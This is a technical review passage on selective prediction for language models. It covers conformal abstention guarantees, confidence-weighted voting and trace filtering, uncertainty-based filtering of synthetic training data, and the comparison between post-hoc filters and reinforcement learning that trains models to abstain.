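Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested 100 thresholds on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and used the loosest one that passed, without correcting for the number tested. Their target was 10% risk with 95% confidence, but for three small models the test risk exceeded 10% in 9–11% of 500 random splits, instead of at most 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound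 is valid at any sample size. The uncorrected search and the noise in an equally small test set are more likely causes.

### Wrong answers per question and per released answer

Conformal abstention limits the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count a loss of 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With n calibration questions and a target α, they take the loosest threshold for which

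(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, the filter may release up to 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. This small margin is enough because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular set can still produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. The method assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

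Users see only the released answers, so they may care more about selective risk. The two rates are easy to confuse, but they are related by

wrong answers per question = coverage × selective risk.

Suppose the system answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong. The filter meets a 5% conformal target because 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, but 25% of the answers that users see are wrong. At this coverage, a selective risk of 5% would require a conformal target of 1%.

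A milder version of this appears in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' own results for Gemini Pro on questions about people's schedules. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, a filter based on log-probability withheld 22% of the answers and released wrong answers to 8.4% of all questions. That meets the target, but 10.8% of the released answers were wrong. A filter based on agreement with ten samples withheld only 11%, and about 7.3% of its released answers were wrong. On short trivia answers, the two scores did about equally well.

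The formula above can't be applied directly to selective risk. Its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes. Selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter, as it did between 60% and 40% coverage in the ten-answer example at the start. A method's name also doesn't reliably identify which error rate it limits. Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control, but it bounds selective risk. Readers therefore have to check whether the error rate is a share of all questions or of released answers.

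### Selective generation

For free text, a guarantee also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, so "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy" can be correct even if the reference gives his full name. They limit the false discovery rate, which is the selective risk when entailment defines correctness.

The supervised version applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's approach to answers that people have labelled for entailment. A semi-supervised version needs fewer human labels because an entailment model labels further answers. Those automatic labels contain mistakes, so the method uses the identity

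share wrong = share labelled wrong + share wrong but labelled correct − share correct but labelled wrong.

If the model labels 12% of released answers as wrong, but 3% of released answers are correct ones it labelled wrong and another 5% are wrong ones it labelled correct, the true error rate is 12% − 3% + 5% = 14%. The method estimates the 12% from the automatically labelled answers and the other two figures from the human labels. It replaces each estimate with a cautious bound, so the total is unlikely to be too low. It can set thresholds on token probability, agreement among samples, or both.

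Lee and colleagues tested this on search questions with a target error rate of 25% and 98% confidence. The table shows the semi-supervised version, which used 75% of the available human labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

| Model | Coverage | False discovery rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 15.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | 32% | 6.9% |

Replacing a quarter of the human labels with automatic ones made little difference to coverage, which was 75% and 30% for the supervised version with all the human labels. With exact match as the test of correctness, the method could not certify the 25% target for either model, because exact match counted too many good answers as errors.

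The guarantee assumes that calibration and test questions are independent draws from the same distribution. The bounds are conservative, especially for Alpaca, whose error rate was far below the permitted 25%. With a tighter bound, the filter could have released more of Alpaca's answers. If no threshold can meet the target, the algorithm returns the lowest bound it can reach, which may be above the target.

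### Guarantees within groups

A filter can meet its target error rate overall and still let through many wrong answers for some users. If 90% of the released answers are about common topics and 3% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is 5% even when 23% of the other answers are wrong.

Salem and colleagues' method, from July 2026, sets a threshold for every group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, each subject, and each difficulty level within a subject. It divides δ by the number of groups so that all the bounds hold at once. The system first compares a new answer's score with the threshold for its narrowest group and, if the answer fails, tries the next broader group. The method sets each broader group's threshold using only the calibration questions that went unanswered at narrower levels, since the threshold will be applied only to such questions.

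The method assumes that each question's group is known and that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The strict guarantee also requires separate calibration questions for each level of the hierarchy. The version in the main experiments reuses the same questions across levels, which adds an error term to δ. This term averaged under 1% but reached about 34% in the worst case on ARC-Challenge.

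Small groups are hard to certify. When five groups share a δ of 5%, each bound uses 1%, and even a group with no errors needs at least 44 released answers to certify a 10% target. The table gives the results on ARC-Challenge. A violation is a random split in which the overall test risk exceeded 10%.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Violations, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Violations, group thresholds |
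|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 11.0% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 9.0% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 9.4% | 8% | 3.0% |

Most of this improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold to match the group method's coverage, the worst group exceeded the target error rate almost equally often under both methods in five of six settings. The group method is still useful in practice because it finds a safe coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold was set using the coverage the group method had already found.

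ARC-Challenge was also a limited test of group protection. The dataset has no subject labels, so the researchers used the model's confidence to define three difficulty levels as groups. Results for these groups don't show how the method would protect groups such as users who ask about a rare disease.

### When the data change

All of these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied the setting where only some do. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When filtered by its highest probability, it could answer 48% of the mixture at 80% accuracy, and 21% at 90%.

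Training a small classifier to predict errors, using examples from SQuAD and a third dataset, raised these figures to 56% and 29%. A perfect ranking would have reached 75% and 67%. Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to find each coverage, so their results show how well the scores ranked the mixed questions. An operator also has to choose the threshold without those labels.

Salem and colleagues set thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the figures were 31%, 36% and 39%, so the failures weren't just a result of how they had defined the groups. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level cut these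 last figures to between 2% and 7%.

Changing the prompt can raise the risk as much as changing the questions. When a new prompt asked Qwen for reasoning, the risk at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the target. Setting a new threshold on answers to that prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A prompt that only used more formal wording caused no problem.

A few hundred labelled examples from the new setting can be enough to set the threshold. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, calibrating only on new examples gave 0% coverage with 25 examples, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Twenty-five examples were too few because a 10% error target at 95% confidence requires at least 29 released answers, even if none is wrong.

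Meeting a target error rate is even harder when the filter is moved to a different dataset. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated filters on one dataset and used them on another with a 10% target. The filters missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A threshold that adjusted after each answer also missed it in 14, but this result is hard to interpret because the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would release even more answers.

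Kotte also proves that no system can guarantee its selective risk under arbitrary change if it receives correctness labels only for the answers it releases. It has no evidence about the new conditions when it releases its first answer after a change. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers met the target in all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it could not certify the risk. Where the target was achievable, it released 65–97% of the answers. But in deployment, someone would have to check the withheld answers, which is expensive.

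### Guarantees with almost no coverage

A filter that never answers meets every error target in this section, and a filter that rarely answers can meet them too. On ARC-Challenge, Salem and colleagues applied the same procedure to two scores for Qwen, and both had an average risk below the 10% target. The filter based on token probability released 85% of the answers, while the one based on a linear probe released 5%.

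Noisy labels can have the same effect. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, coverage with token probability fell from 85% to 8.5%. Most answers were correct, so the flips mainly marked correct answers as errors, and the bound then required a stricter threshold. A grader that accepts bad answers would be more dangerous, because the filter would then release too many of them.

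Some coverage is impossible to keep, however good the score is. If the model's error rate is μ and the target is α, the filter must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. For example, if 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%, a perfect filter withholds about 33 of the wrong ones. That leaves 67 answers, of which about 7 are wrong. An operator can calculate this minimum from a labelled sample before testing any filter.

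Real filters usually have to withhold far more answers than a perfect filter would. On the harder MMLU-Pro exam, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time. To meet a 10% error target, even a perfect filter would have to withhold at least 51% of the answers, but the actual filters withheld all of them.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20%. The best bound certified only 80 of them (11%), but none of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Extracting data into a fixed format, which had an average error rate of 3%, was certified without any abstention. On NQ-Open, where the average error rate was 80%, no filter could be certified even for the 20% target.

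A claim that a filter guarantees a given risk means little without the filter's coverage. Results should also include how often calibration found no usable threshold, a count that *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* reports as "Fail".

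## Filtering samples before a vote or before training

The scores used to decide whether to release an answer can also help choose among several answers to one question. The system samples answers as in self-consistency, then gives high-confidence samples more weight in the vote or discards the others before voting. Because it still answers every question, the benefit must come from higher accuracy or from the same accuracy with fewer samples.

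Suppose five samples give the answers A, A, A, B and B, with confidence scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. A wins a plain vote by three to two. If each vote is weighted by its confidence score, B wins by 1.7 to 0.9. B also wins if only the two most confident samples vote.

A weighted vote depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Adding 1 to every score would leave the order unchanged, but A would win by 3.9 to 3.7. Two common rules avoid this problem. Softmax weighting replaces each score c with e^(c/T) and rescales the results to add up to one, so only the differences between scores matter. Borda voting uses only the ranks, and gives the sample ranked r out of N a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. T and p control how much confidence counts, and a high T or a p of zero brings back the plain vote.

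| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 2 | A |
| Sum of scores | 0.9 | 1.7 | B |
| Sum of scores, each raised by 1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | A |
| Two most confident samples | 0 | 2 | B |
| Softmax, T = 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | A |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |
| Borda, p = 0.3 | 3.62 | 3.14 | A |
| Borda, p = 1 | 6 | 9 | B |

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the confident samples are more often right. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time. With nine samples, a plain vote is right 73% of the time. If each correct sample counts double, accuracy rises to 94%. But if the model is more confident when it is wrong, so that each wrong sample counts double, accuracy falls to 36%.

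In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 samples got 78.6% of trivia questions right, a confidence-weighted vote got 79.1%, and the single most confident sample got 77.8%. A perfect selector, which picks the correct answer whenever at least one sample contains it, would have reached 87.2%. No weighting can exceed that limit, and confidence weighting gained 0.5 of a possible 8.6 percentage points over the plain vote.

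### Ranking samples within a question

A score can separate easy questions from hard ones well and still be useless for a weighted vote, just as it can fail to find the errors within one dataset or one long output. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated score may be the same for every sample of a question, and then the weighted vote always agrees with the plain vote.

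Taubenfeld and colleagues tested for this by sampling 30 answers to each labelled question and pairing every correct answer with every wrong answer to the same question. Within-question discrimination (WQD) is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. In the five-sample example, WQD is 100% if B is correct and 0% if A is correct.

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs. A question with 30 samples contributes 225 pairs if half are wrong but only 29 if one is wrong, so questions with nearly even splits dominate the figure. Averaging the WQD of each question would give equal weight to every question that contributes pairs.

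The table compares four scores, averaged over nine models and four datasets. The last column shows how many fewer samples a weighted vote needed to match a plain vote.

| Score | Calibration error after rescaling | WQD | Saving with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
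| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, but ranking the four scores by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by savings. Four scores are too few to show how well WQD predicts savings in general, but it measures the property a weighted vote depends on. Even P(True) ordered only 62% of the pairs correctly.

### Confidence-informed self-consistency

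Taubenfeld and colleagues call their weighted vote confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). After sampling each solution, the model rates it in response to a short prompt, and a softmax with temperature T converts the ratings into vote weights. They chose T for each model and type of confidence score using a tenth of the data. The rating adds about 20 tokens to a solution that typically has hundreds, so CISC takes only slightly more computation than an unweighted vote with the same number of samples.

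The tests covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles, with Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. With P(True), ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, a 46% reduction in samples, and five were as accurate as 8.4. Without the softmax step, the reduction at ten samples fell to 32%.

Despite these savings, CISC improved accuracy only slightly. With ten samples each, it was 1.1% more accurate than the plain vote in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%. The savings are large because adding samples beyond ten improves a plain vote so little. An operator limited to ten samples therefore gains less from CISC than one who would otherwise draw more.

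### Self-certainty

Self-certainty takes no extra prompt. It measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the n tokens of an output:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at step i. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.98, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.01. Unlike likelihood, the score at each step doesn't depend on which token the model picked.

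Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, tested self-certainty with Llama 3.1 8B on three maths datasets and one on predicting code output. Choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty averaged 52.7% accuracy, below the 56.2% of plain self-consistency. Borda voting with self-certainty ranks reached 56.5%. The best Borda exponent p rose from about 0.5 with eight samples to 1.2 with 64, so p needs tuning on labelled questions for a gain of about a third of a percentage point over self-consistency.

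How a vote combines the scores matters more. On the MATH dataset with 64 samples, summing the scores for each answer gave 63.5% accuracy, close to the plain vote's 63.4%. Averaging them gave 32.9%, worse than the 46.9% it gave with only eight samples. An average ignores how many samples support an answer, and a larger set is more likely to include a rare wrong answer with a high score.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. When models write code, for example, the sampled programs are almost all different, so there is no majority. Kang and colleagues found that picking the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding on a code-writing benchmark for both models they tested.

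### Deep Think with Confidence

Reasoning models write long solutions, or traces, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide where one went wrong. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DeepConf, a method that scores parts of a trace. Its token score is similar to self-certainty but covers only the most probable tokens. The trace's score is either the lowest average over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, or the average over the last 2,048 tokens (the tail). DeepConf then keeps the top 10% or 90% of traces and takes a weighted vote.

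The table shows accuracy with 512 traces per problem, scored by the tail. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
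| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| Average of 23 model-test pairs | 83.0% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Weighting alone hardly changed the results, so nearly all of the gain came from discarding traces, as did the losses. With the lowest-window score, keeping the top 10% helped in 12 of 20 settings and hurt in 8, with changes from −4.7 to +9.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces share a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

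Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is therefore less than one problem. Fu and colleagues repeated every test 64 times with traces drawn from a large pool, which reduces the noise from sampling traces but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The online version saves tokens by stopping low-confidence traces early. It completes 16 traces to set a cutoff, then stops any later trace whose confidence over the current window falls below it. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the strict cutoff, it used 44–85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 traces, usually with similar or better accuracy. The lenient cutoff saved 19–59%.

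Much of this saving comes from stopping at a consensus. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. Abandoning weak traces under the strict cutoff reduced this to 140 million, and also stopping at a consensus reduced it to 66 million. Under the lenient cutoff, the figures were 194 million and 88 million. A plain vote could stop at a consensus too, so a fair comparison of token use would apply the same stopping rule to both methods.

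### Tests in 2026

Later work mostly confirms that weighting does little. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the broadest test, with eight open models, five benchmarks and eight samples per question. Weighting was not significantly better than the plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, after correction for multiple tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

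This doesn't rule out a gain as small as CISC's, because single benchmarks with 83 to 500 questions are too small to detect it reliably. But the average improvement on the largest benchmark was only 0.15 points. Althoubi tested weighting rather than filtering.

The paper also offers an explanation, based on Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For Qwen3-32B on MATH, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote. Reasoning also cut the share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%, which leaves fewer errors for any weighting to fix.

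Weighting answers by a score can even favour wrong ones. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six scores for Qwen3-8B, a higher answer log-probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A coefficient in a combined model doesn't show how the score would behave alone, but this reversal is a good reason to check a score's direction on labelled answers before using it as a weight.

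The effect of a weighted vote also depends on how the model learned to state its confidence. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), switching from a plain to a weighted vote changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 points, depending on the training method. Accuracy fell for a model whose stated confidence took only a few values.

The evidence on filtering is more mixed. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran DeepConf with 512 traces on four open models and four maths competitions. Average accuracy was 69.2% with a plain vote, 69.8% with votes weighted by mean confidence, and 72.9% with only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence counted. Their own method reached 74.6%. It gives more weight to traces whose confidence rises from the first tenth to the last, and less to the vote count. They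 left out Qwen3 because they expected its training to disrupt this pattern, so the method needs testing on each new model.

Strict filtering lowered accuracy when there were fewer traces. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 128 traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence lowered accuracy on science and maths exam questions from 81.7% to 74.7%, while keeping 90% gave 82.0%. They note that keeping 10% of 128 traces leaves about 13 for the vote, compared with 51 in the original tests.

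*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf outside maths and exams, to agents that carry out tasks on websites. The best version completed 43.8% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for a plain vote.

A plain vote is therefore the sensible default for most operators. Strict filtering is worth testing for operators who can already generate hundreds of traces and have labelled questions to check whether filtering lowers accuracy. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial reasoning models don't provide.

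### Agreement among perturbed paths

Adding random noise to a model's hidden state is another way to get different answers to the same question. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) does this with Coconut, a technique in which a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. The noise shrinks with each step. The system runs the model five times with different noise and releases the most common answer if enough runs agree. Otherwise it abstains, as with majority share among ordinary samples.

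The method needs access to hidden states but no retraining. On five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, requiring all five runs to agree lowered error rates from 40–70% to below 15%, and accuracy on maths questions could exceed 95%. These gains come from answering fewer questions, so they don't show that the noise is better than ordinary sampling. A comparison with five ordinary samples from the same model, at the same coverage, would test that.

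### Filtering generated training data

Developers often train one model on solutions written by another. They usually keep only the solutions that reach a known correct answer, which is impractical when answers are expensive to obtain. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, tried filtering solutions by uncertainty instead. Their task was to predict whether a gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays the same after a change such as switching off another gene. Finding the correct answer normally takes a laboratory experiment.

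The study had four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one greedy trace for each question and several sampled ones.
2. The CoCoA score, which combines likelihood with agreement among samples, rated each greedy trace.
3. The researchers sorted the 48,000 greedy traces by predicted outcome and kept the least uncertain 10% of each group.
4. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,800 traces that remained.

The table compares the trained models on held-out questions, with a separate F1 for "up" and "down".

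| Training data | Accuracy | F1, "up" | F1, "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random 10% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| All 48,000 traces | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Least uncertain 10% | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Traces checked against true labels | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The random subset is the most useful comparison because it is the same size as the filtered one. Accuracy with the filtered subset was 9 points higher than with the random subset and 5 points higher than with the full set. The trained model also beat Gemini itself, which scored 0.50.

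However, accuracy is a poor measure here. Roughly four-fifths of the test genes don't change, judging from the published precision and recall, so a model that always answered "the same" would score about 0.8. F1 is better evidence, since such a model would score zero on both "up" and "down", and F1 is also higher with the filtered data.

Filtering raised the share of traces with the right outcome only slightly, from 42% of all traces to 45% of the least uncertain 10%. More than half of the training examples were therefore still wrong, including some errors that Gemini makes confidently.

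### The risk of keeping only easy examples

A single cutoff for all the data tends to keep answers to questions the model finds easy. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty on MATH fell as the problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones right, and every answer to an easy question scores higher than every answer to a hard one. Keeping the top half raises the accuracy of the data from 67.5% to 95%, but it removes all 40 correct answers to hard questions, which may be the examples another model would learn most from.

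The same thing can happen to a whole category of answers. When Stoisser and colleagues used one cutoff for all three outcomes, the F1 for "the same" among the retained traces was 0.12, compared with 0.31 when they used a separate cutoff for each outcome.

Separate cutoffs for each topic, source or difficulty level keep some hard examples in the data. Keeping the most confident trace for every question instead preserves the mix of questions, but it relies on confidence scores to rank traces within a question, and it keeps a wrong answer whenever all the traces are wrong. To check either method, a developer can train one model on the filtered data and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare them on easy and hard questions separately.

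## Filtering after generation compared with training a model to abstain

A filter leaves the model unchanged and withholds some of its answers. Developers can instead train the model to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on the reward for abstaining.

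### How scoring rules reward guessing

Many benchmarks score an "I don't know" the same as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations persist largely because developers optimize their models for such benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The paper applies the same argument to models that can search the web, because guessing can still raise their score when the search finds nothing useful.

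The paper proposes stating confidence targets in the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests alongside them would have little influence. With a target of t, a correct answer would earn one point and an error would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is nine at t = 0.9. This is the answer-or-abstain rule with every score divided by 1 − τ. Stating the target lets the same model score well whatever the target is. If the penalty is unstated, a model that rarely abstains wins when the penalty is small but loses to a more cautious one when it is large.

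In early experiments, Terven and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, either with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, or with a reward that penalized errors. They then scored all the models with the answer-or-abstain rule. Penalizing errors raised the average score per question by 0.13 to 0.34 on TriviaQA and by 0.18 to 0.45 on NQ-Open. But in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the model trained with the penalty still scored below zero, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

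These results support penalizing errors, but they don't show whether the model or a separate filter should decide when to abstain. A model that always guesses, paired with a good filter, can earn the same credit for abstaining as a model that abstains on its own.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. These rewards are double the scores in the answer-or-abstain rule at τ = 0.5. Training compares each response's reward with the average for all sampled responses to the same question. If those responses are one correct answer, three errors and one abstention, the average is −0.4, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If they are three correct answers, one error and one abstention, the average is 0.4, so the abstention becomes less likely.

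Wei and colleagues also trained a version that received −1 for abstaining, the same as for an error. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Trained with −1 for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
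| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and raised accuracy. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the version trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining was wrong on nearly all of them. Some of the benefit carried over to school maths, which was not in the training data. Errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

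The paper compares TruthRL with prompting and other training methods, but not with a filter, so it can't show whether filtering the original model's outputs would have caught the same errors.

### Better answers or better abstention?

Zhang and colleagues compared filtering with training a model to abstain in October 2026. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on factual questions from NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. The models reasoned before answering and had no documents to consult. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they trained a TruthRL model and recorded its coverage, then set filters on the original model to match that coverage.

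At a given coverage, a method can lower the risk by answering more questions correctly or by choosing better which questions to leave unanswered. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly:

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here c is the coverage and r₀ is the error rate of the untrained model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the untrained model got wrong.

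Suppose the untrained model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 60 and abstains on 40, and 34 of those 40 are questions it used to get wrong, so G_dis is 85%. Among the 60 answers, training has corrected four and made one correct answer wrong, so G_ans is 3/60, or 5%. That leaves 50 − 34 − 3 = 13 errors, a risk of 21.7%. A filter that withheld 40 answers, 34 of them wrong, but couldn't change the other 60 would leave 16 errors, a risk of 26.7%.

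The table gives the averages over the nine combinations.

| Method | Unanswered questions that were originally wrong (G_dis) | Net gain in correct answers (G_ans) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: mean log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Filter: P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Filter: semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

Semantic entropy was as good as TruthRL at finding the questions to leave unanswered. TruthRL still had a lower average risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because it gave better answers.

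Filtering by mean log-probability did little better than withholding answers at random. Random withholding would give a G_dis of about 55%, because the untrained models were wrong on about that share of questions, judging from the published risks. The mean was taken over only the tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If this filter had been the only comparison, TruthRL's abstention would have looked far better than what filtering can achieve.

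### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy might provide it too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then adding a filter. They call this combination TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select").

They compared it with TruthRL and two other methods, using the same training data. R-Tuning (2024) fine-tunes a model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and the unsure answers count as abstentions. The other method, from *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each row of the table gives average risks at the coverage of the method named first.

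| Abstention training | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, untrained model | Semantic entropy after accuracy training | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Filtering the untrained model's outputs by semantic entropy was already better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Training the model for accuracy and filtering its outputs with a probe gave an average risk 8.1 percentage points below R-Tuning, 9.4 below UCPO and 1.5 below TruthRL. The TruthRL figure is an average over three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

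TAPS's lead over TruthRL is much less secure than its other two leads. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine with Qwen3-8B but only eight of the 18 with the other two models. On those two models, its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The comparisons also overlap, because the three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage. TAPS therefore did about as well as TruthRL on two models and better on one. All three models are small, and the tests covered only short factual answers.

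Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it could make confidence scores worse. For Llama, the AUROC of likelihood, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially. Probes were less affected because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model. An operator who trains a model further should therefore retest its confidence scores.

### Why a trained model's coverage is hard to change

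A model trained to abstain has no threshold to adjust, so changing its coverage usually means retraining it with a different reward. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even this had little effect. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining gave coverages within 5 points of each other in eight of the nine combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop suddenly, and further increases changed it only slightly.

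Wei and colleagues found a larger effect on CRAG, where Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions under the same three rewards. Changing the reward can therefore control coverage in some settings, but each new level of coverage requires another training run.

Putting the confidence target in the prompt could avoid retraining. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several targets in its prompts and a reward penalty matched to each. Raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the model's coverage on TriviaQA by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a version trained with a reward that ignored the target, so matching the penalty to the target gave no extra control.

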